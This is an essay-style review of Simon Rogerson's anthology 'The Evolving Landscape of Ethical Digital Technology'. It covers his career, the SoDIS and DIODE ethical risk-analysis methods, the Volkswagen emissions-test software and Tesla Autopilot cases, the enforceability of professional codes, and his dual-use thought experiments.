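# Simon Rogerson's "The Evolving Landscape of Ethical Digital Technology"

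## The book, its author and its arrangement

*The Evolving Landscape of Ethical Digital Technology* (2022) is a collection of papers by the British academic Simon Rogerson on the ethics of computing. Of its 27 chapters, 25 are papers that Rogerson wrote, alone or with colleagues, between 1995 and 2020. The other two are a new introduction and conclusion. The papers cover how computing affects people and what those who plan, build and run computer systems owe to everyone the systems affect.

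Rogerson's book appeared in September 2021 but carries a 2022 copyright date, so references to it give either year. The publisher is Auerbach, an imprint of the Taylor and Francis group, although Rogerson names CRC Press, which the group also owns, in his own publication list. The book is the first of a trilogy, followed by *Ethical Digital Technology in Practice* (2022) and *Imagine! Ethical Digital Technology for Everyone* (2023).

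In the earliest papers, Rogerson writes of computer ethics and IS/IT (information systems and information technology). Later he prefers information ethics and ICT (information and communication technology), and more recently digital ethics and digital technology. The underlying idea has changed very little. Rogerson (1997), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, gave the goal of information ethics as integrating IT and human values so that the technology advances and protects those values without damaging them. Rogerson, in *Reimagining digital technology for everybody*, an article about the finished trilogy, defines digital ethics in nearly the same words but leaves out protecting the values. Both definitions state an aim without specifying which values count or what to do when a system serves one value but harms another. A shared medical record, for example, can help a patient's treatment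 but reduce the patient's privacy.

### From failed systems to ethics

Rogerson took a degree in computational science at Dundee in 1972 and went straight into industry as a programmer at Thorn Lighting. *Curriculum Vitae* (Rogerson, 2022) lists his next jobs as senior systems analyst, technical systems manager at Thorn EMI from 1976, and computer services manager there from 1981. In 1983 he left to teach at Leicester Polytechnic, which later became De Montfort University.

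Rogerson's task was to give computing students some sense of how the work really goes, which meant explaining why systems fail. In an interview for the *Making A Difference Award (2005)*, given by the Computers & Society special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a US-based computing society, he said he had seen little success and a lot of failure in industry, and thought this was typical of the time. By the early 1990s he was convinced that the problem was developers' narrow view, and that they needed to consider far more of what surrounded a system. He came across computer ethics only after that, through the writings of the American philosopher Deborah Johnson.

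Rogerson came to ethics while looking for a cure for failing projects, whereas the academics he met in the field, mostly philosophers, were trying to explain what they observed. He therefore promises that a wider view will both spare people harm and produce systems that work. But a system can work and still do harm, as when software for tracking employees does exactly what the client ordered but wrongs the employees. Nobody in the IT department would list that software among the failures. When he recalls this history in the interview, Rogerson does not compare projects run with a wide view to projects run with a narrow one.

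On 28 March 1995 he opened the first ETHICOMP, a conference on the social and ethical effects of computing that he had conceived, and launched a research centre there, De Montfort's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility. By the publisher's account, Rogerson became Europe's first professor of computer ethics in 1998. He directed the centre until 2010, founded a journal and edited it until 2021, and helped to write the Software Engineering Code, a code of ethics that the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society adopted. (The publisher has him co-directing ETHICOMP until 2013; his own CV has 2015.)

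The introduction to *The Evolving Landscape of Ethical Digital Technology* begins with part of that opening speech. Rogerson told the conference that social, political, economic and technological turbulence was restructuring organisations and changing people's jobs, and that information was the fuel of technological change. He now adds, "It could be describing today", which is true, but the passage is so general that it would fit most years since computers entered offices.

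### Five themes, twenty-five dated papers

Rogerson groups the papers by theme and prints the year of each beside its title.

| Part | Papers | Years | Pages | Matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Journey | 5 | 1995–2018 | 50 | Overviews of the field |
| Process | 5 | 1996–2019 | 68 | How professionals plan and build systems |
| Product | 7 | 1998–2020 | 91 | Particular systems and their effects |
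| Future | 3 | 1998–2015 | 29 | Looks ahead, from three different dates |
| Education | 5 | 1996–2020 | 46 | Teaching ethics to computing students and professionals |

Product is the longest and most varied part of Rogerson's book. It covers smart cards, electronic patient records, internet voting, people's digital identities, the software scandals at Volkswagen and Tesla, technology with both harmless and harmful uses, and older people cut off from online services during the COVID-19 pandemic.

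Rogerson kept the papers in their original form wherever possible, so a reader can compare papers from different years. The Future part puts forecasts from 1998, 2004 and 2015 side by side, presumably with their mistakes uncorrected. A worry about exclusion in the first paper, from 1995, returns in the 2020 paper on older people, where it concerns services that had already moved online.

The papers are also unevenly spread over time. Thirteen come from 1995 to 2005, four from the next eleven years, and eight from 2017 to 2020. The Product part has nothing between internet voting in 2003 and the car makers in 2017, the period when smartphones and social networks became common. For particular technologies, the book therefore offers an early view and a late view more than a continuous record. Rogerson also chose the papers himself, from a list of several hundred publications, and in 2020 he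 could have favoured the ones that had aged well.

Another drawback is repetition, which Rogerson defends in the introduction. He says that repeating a message helps people to understand and retain it, that the papers were for different audiences, and that readers need the history. He cites research on persuasion for the first reason. Chapter 9, from 2001, reuses sections of earlier chapters, and chapters 20 and 21 reuse some of the same material. Part of a thought experiment about the concentration camps appears in both chapter 17 and chapter 26. The phrase "life-blood of society and its organisations", used to describe information in 1995, reappears almost unchanged in the summary of the 2001 paper.

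That defence works better for the original articles than for the anthology. Someone who read one paper in a trade magazine had probably never seen the conference version, but the reader of the book gets both. Rogerson also takes some of the repetition as a sign that old ethical problems still need work. He may well be right, but only new cases can show whether they do. A reprinted paragraph is weak evidence because it shows only that his view hasn't changed.

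### "Cyberspace: The Ethical Frontier"

The first paper in the book began as a newspaper article in the *Times Higher Education Supplement* of 9 June 1995. Rogerson wrote it with Terrell Ward Bynum, who directed a research centre on computing and society at Southern Connecticut State University.

Rogerson and Bynum (1995), in *Cyberspace*, begin with dependence, writing that society deals with people through records such as national insurance, driving licence and bank account numbers. They call these "digital icons" and say that a person without them becomes an invisible non-citizen with little hope of help in time of need. They argue that dependence leads to inequality. As jobs, schooling, medical care, shopping and voting move onto networks, wealth and power flow to the "information rich", mostly well-educated citizens of industrialised countries, while the "information poor", who live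 in rich countries as well as poor ones, fall further behind. Rogerson and Bynum expect social turmoil as a result.

They give no figures for the gap, and they leave a necessary step in the argument unstated. A bank's new website doesn't harm people without computers until the bank closes its branch. How bad the gap becomes depends on whether banks, employers and governments keep the old way of doing things alongside the new one.

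Their programme for action has three headings, which were also the themes of the first ETHICOMP:

- *Ethical development* concerns the way people build systems. Developers should identify and debate the dilemmas in a proposed system and bring clients and users into the work. Mary Prior, a colleague at De Montfort, had even suggested at the conference that computer professionals take a Hippocratic oath.
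- *Ethical technology* concerns the technologies that go into a system. Someone should examine each advance from an ethical standpoint before anyone applies it to a business or social problem.
- *Ethical application* concerns strategies for use. Here Rogerson and Bynum look mainly to lawmakers and public policy, with questions about unemployment, the exploitation of poor countries and access for people who cannot afford a connection.

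Rogerson and Bynum compare information technology with drugs. The pharmaceutical industry weighs the pros and cons of a new drug with great care because an ill-conceived one can injure or kill the patient. Information technology can also injure and kill, they argue, so it deserves the same care. This is a sound reason to check technology before release, but the comparison helps less with how to check it. A drug has a stated purpose, a dose and a patient, so a trial can measure whether it works and what else it does. Rogerson and Bynum call computing the most flexible technology ever devised, and that flexibility makes such a trial hard to design: the same database can hold library loans or police files. Drug makers also answer to regulators who can refuse a product. Rogerson and Bynum propose no equivalent, and they don't say who would scrutinise the technology or what would count as failing.

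Rogerson and Bynum suggest that the world seems to ignore these high stakes because computing enters everyday life without anyone noticing. Their example is a library in the Vatican where, they say, the computers showing digital copies impress visitors more than the manuscripts do. It is an odd example, since those visitors clearly noticed the computers. They also report a much larger claim by the philosopher Krystyna Gorniak, who thought that computing would lead to a new ethical theory on the scale of Kant's or Bentham's. Rogerson's later work draws on existing theories instead.

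### The other Journey papers

*But IS IT Ethical?*, also from 1995, first appeared as a two-page article in a magazine for data-processing managers. Rogerson argues that restructuring around IT has an ethical side at every point, and that organisations which ignore it will suffer for putting systems in the wrong place, in the wrong way or at the wrong time. *Information Ethics: The Second Generation* (1996), again with Bynum, is a call to other researchers. The two argue that the field's pioneers had mostly commented on computing and that a second generation should work out strategies practitioners can use, a view that fits Rogerson's own move from industry in search of tools.

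*A Review of Information Ethics* (2010) takes the longest historical view of the field itself. Rogerson begins with Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* credits with founding the subject in the 1940s. He then reviews the main definitions later writers proposed, asks what they mean for ICT developers, and discusses privacy, property and crime.

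The fifth paper, from 2018, examines the technology of tourism through archives and interviews, with the travel firm Thomas Cook as its case. The chapter's section headings run from horse and carriage through the railway and the telegraph to electronic cash, smartphone apps and virtual reality. Rogerson proposes a "chronological taxonomy" linking tourism, technology and ethics. Such a taxonomy sorts cases into classes and orders them by date, so a reader could in principle check whether a moral problem arrived with the computer or had come up earlier, for example with the telegraph. That would be useful in a field whose members often say their problems are new. Rogerson presents the structure as embryonic and the data as limited, but then suggests that the structure could be valuable across all empirical research, which is a broad claim to base on one travel company. An addendum from December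 2020 deals with saving the Thomas Cook archive after the firm's collapse.

### Process and product

The book's second and third parts rest on a distinction between process and product, which is clearest in *Preparing IT Professionals of the Future* (Rogerson, 2014), a paper in the fifth part. Rogerson describes the distinction as a simple framework for looking at a system from two sides. *Process* is what professionals do when they research, develop and deliver a system. The standard for process is virtue in Aristotle's sense, which means that the professional knows an action is right in the circumstances and does it for the right motive. *Product* is the resulting system and its possible effects on people, society and the environment. Rogerson looks for "technological integrity" in the product and gives two examples of how to judge it. A Kantian would ask about duties, above all the duty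 never to treat people merely as means, and a utilitarian would add up the good and bad consequences.

In a hospital booking system, for example, whether the developers told the hospital about a fault they had found, and whether they did so out of honesty, are questions of process. Whether patients without a smartphone can still get an appointment is a question of product. Conscientious developers can still build a system that excludes those patients, while careless ones may avoid doing so by luck. Software has no motives to judge, which seems a good reason to use a different kind of ethics for the product than for the process.

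The product side is the less settled of the two. Kant wrote about the conduct of persons, so his test has to be adapted for a machine, for instance by asking whether the system deceives its users or uses them for a purpose they never agreed to. The two tests can also disagree. Software that detects benefit fraud might save a great deal of public money but wrongly accuse a few claimants. A utilitarian could accept that, depending on the numbers, but a Kantian would probably object to how those few are treated. Rogerson's framework shows developers what to examine, but he does not say which test should take priority, so they still have to decide.

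No part of the book is devoted to the older heading of ethical application. In the newer scheme, the questions about jobs, access and public policy that came under that heading mostly come under product, as effects of a system, even where the people able to act on them are legislators who did not help build it.

Process and product also overlap in practice. In a later article, *Practical digital ethics*, Rogerson wants ethical issues dealt with during the process and embedded in the product, and embedding is itself part of the developers' work. To do it, they have to know during development whom the system will affect. Rogerson calls these people stakeholders, meaning anyone a system significantly affects, including those who neither ordered it nor use it. The Software Development Impact Statement (SoDIS) is a method for asking how each task in a project might harm them.

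## Responsibility while software is being built

The Process part of Rogerson's book is based on the claim that a software project can finish on time, stay within budget and meet its specification, yet still fail the people it affects. Software companies usually call a project a failure if it misses any of these targets. Rogerson makes the argument most clearly in chapter 10, which he wrote with Don Gotterbarn of the Software Engineering Ethics Research Institute at East Tennessee State University.

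In *Responsible Risk Assessment with Software Development*, Gotterbarn and Rogerson (2005) blame many significant software failures on developers limiting their risk analysis to what they can quantify, such as cost and delay, and taking a narrow view of the project's scope.

Gotterbarn's earlier conference paper, *Reducing Software Failures*, discusses Aegis, the radar system the American warship Vincennes was using when it shot down an Iranian airliner. By his account, Aegis met its budget, its schedule and every requirement the developer and the customer had set. But its messages were unclear to sailors working in a hostile environment, and he calls the user interface a primary factor in the shooting.

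Gotterbarn thinks the designers overlooked the sailors and their working conditions, so a method for noticing such things might have helped. Such a method would help less when developers already know about a fault and don't fix it, because they need a reason to fix it or someone with the power to make them.

### Scope and bad news

In chapter 7, a paper from 1996, Rogerson looked for weak points in project management. The paper appears to have also been published as a chapter in a volume edited by Pitt, Myers and Hall (1997). The 1997 chapter is about whether project management caters for ethical issues, and it examines a single approach to project management. The headings in *The Evolving Landscape of Ethical Digital Technology* include two steps of that approach, "Visualise what the goal is" and "Tell people what is going on". They also include two "ethical hotspots": the scope of consideration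 and the information that the client receives.

A manager who sets a project's goal also decides, often unintentionally, whose interests the project will consider. Anyone left out at that point will probably stay out, because the later tasks all follow from the goal. Keeping people informed is hard because a manager with bad news has an interest in delaying it. Both problems could arise in most projects, since every project has a scope and nearly every one has a client, but one approach to project management is weak evidence that these are the main trouble spots everywhere.

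Chapter 9, from 2001, applies the same pair of concerns to information strategy, where an organisation plans which systems it should have. Its headings highlight defining the scope of the planning exercise and presenting the final output to the client. If the planners have left somebody out, even a careful project manager may inherit the omission.

### How SoDIS works

SoDIS is mainly a response to the problem of scope. Gotterbarn and Rogerson modelled it on the environmental impact statement, in which a builder sets out the damage a project is likely to do and the steps to limit it. In *An Ethical Decision Support Tool*, Gotterbarn says that the most significant part of such a statement is the process of developing it and what the developers discover along the way. The US National Science Foundation funded part of the research. The grant abstract on the research funding database Grantome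 included a plan to refine the process for adoption in national and international standards.

The analysis has four stages. In the first, the analyst chooses a project type, and the accompanying software, SoDIS Project Auditor, supplies a standard list of stakeholder roles for that type. A business project has stockholders, for example, and a military one doesn't. The analyst then adds roles that the list lacks and names the actual people or groups who fill them. Three questions guide the search:

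- Whose behaviour, daily routine or work process will the project affect?
- Whose circumstances, job, livelihood or community will it affect?
- Whose experiences will it affect?

Gotterbarn's list of possible stakeholders includes users' families, social institutions and the natural environment. He admits that an analyst has to strike a balance between listing too many remote parties and missing people who matter.

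The second stage is to list the project's tasks, which are normally already in the project plan. In the third, the analyst takes every pairing of a task with a stakeholder and asks a set of structured questions about it, each beginning "Might this task...". The version in *Reducing Software Failures* has 32 standard questions, and analysts can add their own. The questions draw on codes of ethics for computing and on ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promises".

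A "yes" leads to the fourth stage. The analyst writes down the concern, judges how significant it is and proposes a remedy, which may mean changing the task, deleting it or adding a new one. In the version Gotterbarn describes, nobody can edit a concern after adding it, which makes it harder to tone down an awkward entry before a manager sees it.

Gotterbarn illustrates the software with a project called Cyclone Launch. One task is to list organisations to test the product. The analyst is concerned that if the testers haven't finished before a presentation, the audience will have wasted their time.

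To illustrate all four stages, suppose a firm is building an internet filter for a school. In the first stage, the standard list would probably include the school as customer, the teachers and pupils as users, and the firm's own staff. The question about livelihoods and communities might add a health charity whose website the filter could block by mistake. The charity has no contract with anyone in the project and may never learn that the filter exists.

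In the second stage the firm might list tasks such as compiling the blocked words, recording blocked requests and installing the filter in classrooms. The third and fourth stages could then produce entries like these:

| Task | Stakeholder | Might this task... | Concern | Severity | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compile the blocked words | Pupils | fail to consider their needs? | A block on "breast" hides pages about cancer | Significant | New task: test the list on health sites |
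| Record blocked requests | Pupils | cause them harm? | Staff see who searched for help with abuse at home | Critical | Changed task: store no names |
| Install the filter | Teachers | waste their resources? | Prepared lessons stop working | Minor | New task: warn teachers a week ahead |

The middle row shows a limit of the method. A school might want to store names so that it can help a child who is being abused, and storing none would prevent this. SoDIS raises the problem early, while the design is still easy to change, but the people in the room must still decide between the pupil's privacy and protection. They do so without the pupil, because the analyst answers the questions on each stakeholder's behalf.

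Gotterbarn defends relying on the analyst by comparing SoDIS with a method by the software engineer Barry Boehm, in which stakeholders state what would count as a win for them and then negotiate. He objects that Boehm's method would favor people who can describe their interests well, and that some requirements should not be negotiable at all. Both objections are fair, but an analyst can also misjudge what a stranger needs, and SoDIS could easily include interviews with some of the people on the list.

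### The amount of work

The number of questions grows quickly. Take an invented project with 10 tasks, 8 stakeholders and 30 questions:

10 × 8 × 30 = 2,400 questions

Answering 2,400 questions at a minute each would take 40 hours. One more stakeholder would add 300 questions, and one more task would add 240. Because remedies are often new tasks, a thorough analysis gets longer as remedies are added. Real projects can have hundreds of tasks.

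Gotterbarn calls this a "major clerical task" and offers the software to help. The software keeps track of the answers, and a single click can answer "no" for all stakeholders. Some such shortcut is unavoidable, since most of the pairings will be irrelevant. But an analyst who is tired or behind schedule can use the same click to skip a pairing that matters, and the finished record would look the same as if the analyst had considered it.

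An exercise Rogerson set his students at De Montfort gives some idea of the effort involved. They analysed a production control system for CHEMCO, an invented chemical company. Teams of three or four worked in a computer laboratory over several weeks, each covering some of the stakeholders, and then condensed their findings into a report for the company's board. Rogerson presents it as a good exercise, and it sounds like one, but a commercial team would have to budget for those hours.

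### Evidence for the method

Gotterbarn first tried the approach in his own classes, with what he calls positive results. He later mentioned tests in the UK and the USA that helped identify risks early, but gave no figures. By 2005, he and Rogerson reported that SoDIS had worked in different kinds of projects on several continents. They write that the wider analysis reduced or eliminated the impacts of many risks that had previously gone unnoticed.

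People who look hard enough can find many risks in almost any plan, so the number of new risks found is not, by itself, good evidence that SoDIS picks out the dangerous ones. Researchers could test this by giving novices the documents of failed projects and checking whether they find the known causes of failure. The researchers would also need to include successful projects and count the false alarms.

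Such a test would also need a comparison group, because teams that spent forty hours thinking about what could go wrong would probably find something new with any method. A fair test would give the same plans and the same amount of time to two sets of teams, one using SoDIS and the other an ordinary risk checklist.

Gotterbarn and Rogerson say that the successes of SoDIS in these projects provide "strong evidence" that a side-effect of narrowing a project's objectives is a root cause of IT project failures. Those successes alone don't show this. If a wider search finds more risks, then a narrow search misses some, but it doesn't follow that the missed risks caused the failures. Testing that would require following many projects to the end to see whether the ones with a wider scope failed less often, allowing for their size, their funding and the skill of the teams.

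Whether narrow objectives lead to failure also depends on what "failure" means. Gotterbarn tries to widen the word to cover software that meets its requirements but harms people. In that sense the claim is true almost by definition, because a team that never considers outsiders is more likely to hurt them. In the older sense of software that is late, over budget or missing functions, the claim is factual and could be false, since a team with narrow objectives has less to do and might well finish sooner.

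Gotterbarn cites a 1993 study of 16 projects by Farbey, Land and Targett, who found that organisations took a "disappointingly narrow" view when evaluating IT investments. Apart from vendors, everyone involved in the evaluation came from inside the organisation. This is good evidence that narrowness was common, but as Gotterbarn reports it, the study doesn't link narrowness to how the projects turned out. Rahanu, Davies and Rogerson do look at outcomes in *Ethical Analysis of Software Failure Cases*. They analysed ten failures and identified professional duties whose neglect often goes with failure. But they didn't compare these with successful projects, where teams may have neglected the same duties just as often.

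Much of the other writing on SoDIS comes from people who were promoting it. In *SoDIS SEPIA*, Clear, McHaney and Gotterbarn (2004) describe a research alliance that began in 2001 and linked universities and companies in New Zealand, Australia and the United States. In *Using SoDIS as a Risk Analysis Process*, Gotterbarn and Clear (2004) say that the alliance aims to spread the use of SoDIS in industry and education, and they demonstrate the method through "brief illustrative case studies". With Choon Kwan, they later wrote a handbook chapter on it, *A Practical Mechanism for Ethical Risk Assessment* (2009). Inventors usually run the first trials of a method, and their involvement doesn't make the reported results wrong. But they also know best how to make the method work, so other people may get less out of it.

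A more modest claim is easier to accept: a team that works through SoDIS will probably find some risks that it would have missed.

### Tasks in combination

SoDIS examines tasks one at a time, so it can miss risks that arise from several tasks together. Suppose the school filter records the computer and time of each blocked request, but no names. Another task stores which pupil logged in to which computer, and when. Each record looks fairly harmless alone, but anyone who combines them can see who searched for what.

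Checking pairs of tasks would add 10,800 questions to the invented project above, because ten tasks make 45 pairs, and checking groups of three would add more. An experienced analyst would presumably check only combinations of tasks that share data or equipment, but the result would then depend on the analyst's judgement about which tasks those are.

Stan Szejko and Przemyslaw Ryba, who worked on SoDIS in Gdansk, found a different problem. They point out in *Extending the SoDIS Process* that the original method merges the customer's effort with the supplier's. They separate the two, giving each its own stakeholders, risks and new tasks across four phases from planning to deployment. This makes it clearer who has to act. In the filter example, the firm can test the blocked words, but only the school can decide who reads the log.

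Szejko and Ryba also built a prototype and acknowledge its limits. The new tasks the analysis produces are not linked to the project's time axis, so somebody has to enter them in the schedule by hand. This matters because a remedy with no date and nobody assigned to it is easy to drop when the project runs late.

### Building ethics into existing methods

SoDIS asks a team to carry out an extra exercise, but in chapter 8 of the book Rogerson tries changing the development method itself. Rogerson, Weckert and Simpson (2000), in *An ethical review of information systems development*, argue that most development tools concentrate on technical issues and offer few, if any, guidelines on moral ones. They propose mapping the relevant clauses of a professional code of ethics onto each stage of the method. They use the Australian Computer Society's code and SSADM (structured systems analysis and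 design method), a British procedure that takes a team through analysis and design in a fixed order.

The mapping is attractive because developers would meet the ethical question during work they have to do anyway. However, it has to be redone for every method, and methods change. Chapter 11, from 2019, includes a new ethical review of current practice, nineteen years after the review of SSADM.

DIODE, a later tool that Rogerson helped to design, avoids this by not depending on any particular method. Harris, Duquenoy and colleagues, in *Ethical Assessment of New Technologies*, developed it for the ethics group of BCS, the British professional body for computing. Companies and government departments had been asking the group about the ethics of one new technology after another, and its members thought that the people asking should learn to answer for themselves. The name stands for five stages:

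1. Define the technology or project and the ethical questions about it.
2. Analyse the issues, including who might be affected and the risks and rewards for them.
3. Evaluate the options, which often include going ahead with safeguards or checkpoints.
4. Determine the decision, give the reasons, and say what would cause a rethink.
5. Explain the decision to others, in public where possible.

Harris and colleagues provide two channels for assessing technology. A government or think tank might use the strategic channel to assess a technology in general, such as radio-frequency identity tags, and a company would use the other to assess a specific product that contains it. Under its checklist, the company considers whether anyone has recently made a strategic assessment and, if not, whether it is willing to proceed without one.

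Unlike SoDIS, DIODE has the user weigh rewards against risks, and it starts before there is a task list. But it gives less help with the details. One item asks whether the user has identified "all the main parties who could foreseeably be affected", and a user who has forgotten the health charity will tick the box in good faith. Harris and colleagues suggest SoDIS Project Auditor as a supporting tool, which would help because its questions prompt the user to look for affected parties.

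They also expect most assessments of specific projects to be at least partly commercially sensitive and to go only to "appropriate stakeholders", so the people outside the company who bear the risk might never see the reasoning. Early feedback was mostly favourable, but everyone who had tested DIODE by then had some grounding in commercial ethics, and several testers doubted that lay users, a large part of the intended audience, could teach themselves to use it.

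Dependencies mapping, which Rogerson developed with Sara Wilford and Ben Fairweather for work on personal health monitoring, comes closest to addressing the problem of combinations. It consists of a set vocabulary, a way of drawing diagrams, tables of relationships and written commentaries. A map can show several kinds of relationship between people, processes and objects, and the analyst doesn't have to start from a list of stakeholders or tasks. On a map of the school filter, lines could connect both the log of blocked requests and the login records to the same pupil, giving a reader a fair chance of spotting the danger. The analyst would still have to know that both records existed and draw those lines.

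## Responsibility for the systems that result

SoDIS would have done little good at Volkswagen, because people building the software knew it was meant to cheat. Volkswagen's software is the clearest case of wrongdoing among the systems Rogerson judges in the Product part of his book.

### Volkswagen's test software

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which add to ozone and fine particles near the ground, so regulators limit how much a car may emit. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody needs to turn the steering wheel. Software can recognise these conditions from readings the car already takes. Volkswagen's software disabled functions of the emission control system unless it detected that a test was probably under way (EEJournal, 2015). The cars therefore passed the test. On the road, they had more power and better fuel economy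 but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx. According to EEJournal, about 11 million cars built between 2009 and 2015 were affected.

Chapter 16 of the book reprints Rogerson's 2017 paper on Volkswagen and Tesla. His 2018 column *Ethics Omission Increases Gases Emission*, which is free to read, covers only Volkswagen. In it, he dates the software to 2006, when the company was designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American emissions limits due the next year. Engineers working under two senior managers, Jens Hadler and Richard Dorenkamp, could not meet the limits and wrote software to pass the test instead. Some people had doubts, but those in the discussions were told not to get caught and to destroy related documents. In January 2017 the US Justice Department announced that Volkswagen would plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty over a scheme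 to sell about 590,000 cars in the United States.

Rogerson then compares the engineers' conduct with the Software Engineering Code and finds eight clauses breached:

| Clause | Duty | Rogerson's finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.03 | Approve software only with good reason to think it safe and harmless to the environment | NOx damages both health and the environment |
| 1.04 | Disclose dangers to the appropriate people | No evidence that any software engineer did |
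| 1.06 | Avoid deception about software | Volkswagen praised the software in public, and engineers probably knew the claims were false |
| 2.07 | Report issues of social concern to the employer or client | Some people raised concerns but then went along with the deception |
| 3.03 | Address the legal and environmental issues in a project | Engineers may not have known that the software was illegal, but ignorance is no defence |
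| 6.06 | Obey the law, with rare exceptions in the public interest | The company put its prosperity first |
| 6.07 | Describe the software accurately | It did what its designers wanted, which was to deceive |
| 6.13 | Report serious breaches to the authorities when talking to those involved is hopeless or dangerous | The engineers did not |

The count of eight makes the case look more varied than it is. The engineers released harmful software, misled people, broke the law and kept quiet, and the code covers most of these more than once. The evidence is also uneven. Clause 2.07 requires engineers to report their concerns to the employer, and by Rogerson's account somebody at Volkswagen raised concerns internally. If any engineers did so, they met at least part of that requirement. But the main finding doesn't depend on clause 2.07, because nobody could have had good reason to approve this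 software under clause 1.03.

Rogerson applies the code to everyone responsible for planning, designing, programming or implementing software, whatever their job title. This includes the managers, which seems right, since they authorised the work. He also thinks emissions software should count as safety critical, the category for software whose failure can kill or seriously injure people, but he sees no sign that car makers treat it that way.

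### Tesla's public test

In the book's broader paper, *Is professional practice at risk following the Volkswagen and Tesla revelations?*, Rogerson (2017) applies the code to both companies and uses the results, together with other people's analyses, to assess the software engineering profession. He criticises Tesla for testing an unfinished (beta) version of Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, on the public.

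Rogerson presents both cases as a drive for efficiency and effectiveness "without proper ethical consideration". That description fits Tesla better than Volkswagen, where people had considered the matter and hid it. Tesla ran its test in the open, so the moral problem is mainly one of consent. A driver who switches on unfinished software can accept the risk, at least if they understand it, but a cyclist in the next lane has no say.

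Tesla could answer that no private track reproduces everything that happens on public roads, and that holding back software that prevents crashes also leads to deaths. The strength of this answer depends on how often cars crash with and without the software on similar roads, and on who checks the figures. Under the code, engineers need a well-founded belief that software is safe before they approve it, so they shouldn't be testing its safety on the public.

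### Codes without sanctions

It is easier to show that engineers broke a code of ethics than that the code could have stopped them. When the Volkswagen scandal prompted debate on this in October 2015, Merkel, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, argued in *A code of ethics in IT* that such codes lacked any means of enforcement. The article discussed the Australian Computer Society's code, which puts the public interest first. But businesses pay most IT workers, and they mostly want the work to serve the business. Lawyers, accountants and engineers in older fields have bodies with legal backing that control entry to the profession. Most IT workers in Australia have no such body, and job advertisements rarely mention credentials, so a company can replace a programmer who refuses to do something unethical.

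Jones (2016) makes the same complaint about sanctions in *Doing the Right Thing* and adds that codes tend to address individuals, although most development happens in teams and organisations. In a large team, each engineer can assume that somebody else has already reported a problem or is responsible for reporting it.

Oliver Burmeister, who chaired the Australian society's committee on computer ethics, defended codes in the same debate. A young profession cannot make membership compulsory, so in his view it has to rely on incentives rather than penalties. He cited the response to two surveys on professional ethics as evidence that values were shifting. The 2006 survey drew 351 responses (1.9%) and the 2013 survey drew 2,315 (12.4%), even though the later survey was open for a shorter time. Growing interest in ethics might explain the rise, but so might better publicity. Answering a survey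 also carries almost no risk for an engineer, whereas reporting an employer can lead to dismissal.

Weckert and Lucas (2013), in *Professionalism in the Information and Communication Technology Industry*, take a position between the two. They think good conduct needs a workplace that encourages it, with discipline for breaches and rewards such as promotion or higher pay. They treat codes and education as parts of that system. Gotterbarn's chapter in their volume has "toothless tiger(s)" in its title, so the problem was familiar to Rogerson's colleagues before the Volkswagen case.

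Rogerson largely accepts the objection. In *Ethics Omission Increases Gases Emission*, he describes Volkswagen as an autocratic company where employees knew they could lose their jobs for underperforming. He also thinks the company's code of conduct, with its clauses on secrecy and promoting the company's interests, was all too compatible with the wrongdoing. He writes that education can give engineers the courage and ability to follow a professional code, but only if they have "structural and psychological supports" at work.

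This is a reasonable reply, but Rogerson gives detail only about the education, which he wants to be practical and broad. An engineer considering reporting Volkswagen would have wanted to know who would read the report, whether the law protected the engineer's job, and who would pay for a lawyer. Rogerson also mentions reducing the opportunity for wrongdoing, which may be more promising because it does not depend on an employee being brave enough to report it. If regulators had routinely measured exhaust on the road, software that recognised laboratory tests would have been useless.

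### The dual-use thought experiment

Chapter 17 deals with dual use, where technology made for a harmless purpose also serves a harmful one. Unlike Volkswagen's engineers, who knew what their software was for, the maker may never find out about the harmful use.

In *Start a Revolution in Your Head!*, a 2020 paper reprinted as chapter 26, Rogerson summarises the two thought experiments behind the chapter. In February 2006 he looked at the building that had housed the gas chamber at Auschwitz and wondered what might have happened if the Nazis had had that year's computers. At home he examined this question using value chain analysis, a business technique that divides an organisation's work into stages and considers how each contributes to the whole. He concluded that many computer applications already in accepted use in 2006 could have served the genocide.

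Rogerson repeated the exercise in 2018. He imagined a world in which all software was free and open source, so anyone could use, copy and change it, and an extreme faction wanted to assemble a system for genocide. After a "cursory inspection" of two online portals for open-source software, he reported finding many items useful for such a system. Testing the idea further would have meant building the system, which would have been immoral. He thinks there is a very good chance that the Holocaust would have "completely succeeded" with modern technology. He intends the experiments to shock, and to convince computing professionals of their obligations to humankind.

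The experiments show that the parts exist. Developers who believe that only weapons makers need to worry about misuse should probably know this. But it is easy to show, since a murderous state could misuse most ordinary administrative tools, including telephones and paper.

The claim about complete success is much harder to support. *Information and Technology in the Holocaust*, a page on a University of Virginia site, treats technology as essential to the genocide. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that better technology would have made the genocide complete. Some people survived because they fled or because neighbours hid them, and others because Germany lost the war. Computers might have made hiding harder, but victims, rescuers and the Allied armies would have had computers too. A thought experiment in which only the killers have them largely assumes its conclusion. It also doesn't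 show how likely a future genocide is, which depends at least as much on politics as on technology.

It is also unclear what the experiments require of someone who writes a general-purpose component. Rogerson recalls a 1977 article by Nadel and Wiener called *Would you sell a computer to Hitler*. That seller knows the customer and can refuse, but an open-source author may never learn who downloads the code. Widder (2022) points out that open-source licences remove the author's control over what others do with the code, and that this is more or less their purpose. An author could write a licence that forbids persecution, but would have to stop calling the code open source, because the widely used Open Source Definition, as LeadDev explains, rules out restrictions on how people use a program. Such a licence would also be unlikely to deter a regime planning mass murder.

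Open source may not be the main issue. A government can buy, commission or seize software, and the 2006 experiment does not depend on free code. Free code matters more to a small group without money or programmers.

Rogerson wants effective ethical scrutiny of new technology. Anyone with some imagination can think of a terrible use for a general-purpose component, so scrutiny based only on whether such a use is possible would either forbid all these components or allow them all. Effective scrutiny would also need to account for how likely the use is and how much the component adds to what the wrongdoers already have. It could also distinguish publishing a component from helping a particular user with it. If a ministry that is persecuting people asks a component's author for support, the author can refuse, just as a seller can.

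### Cards, records, identities and votes

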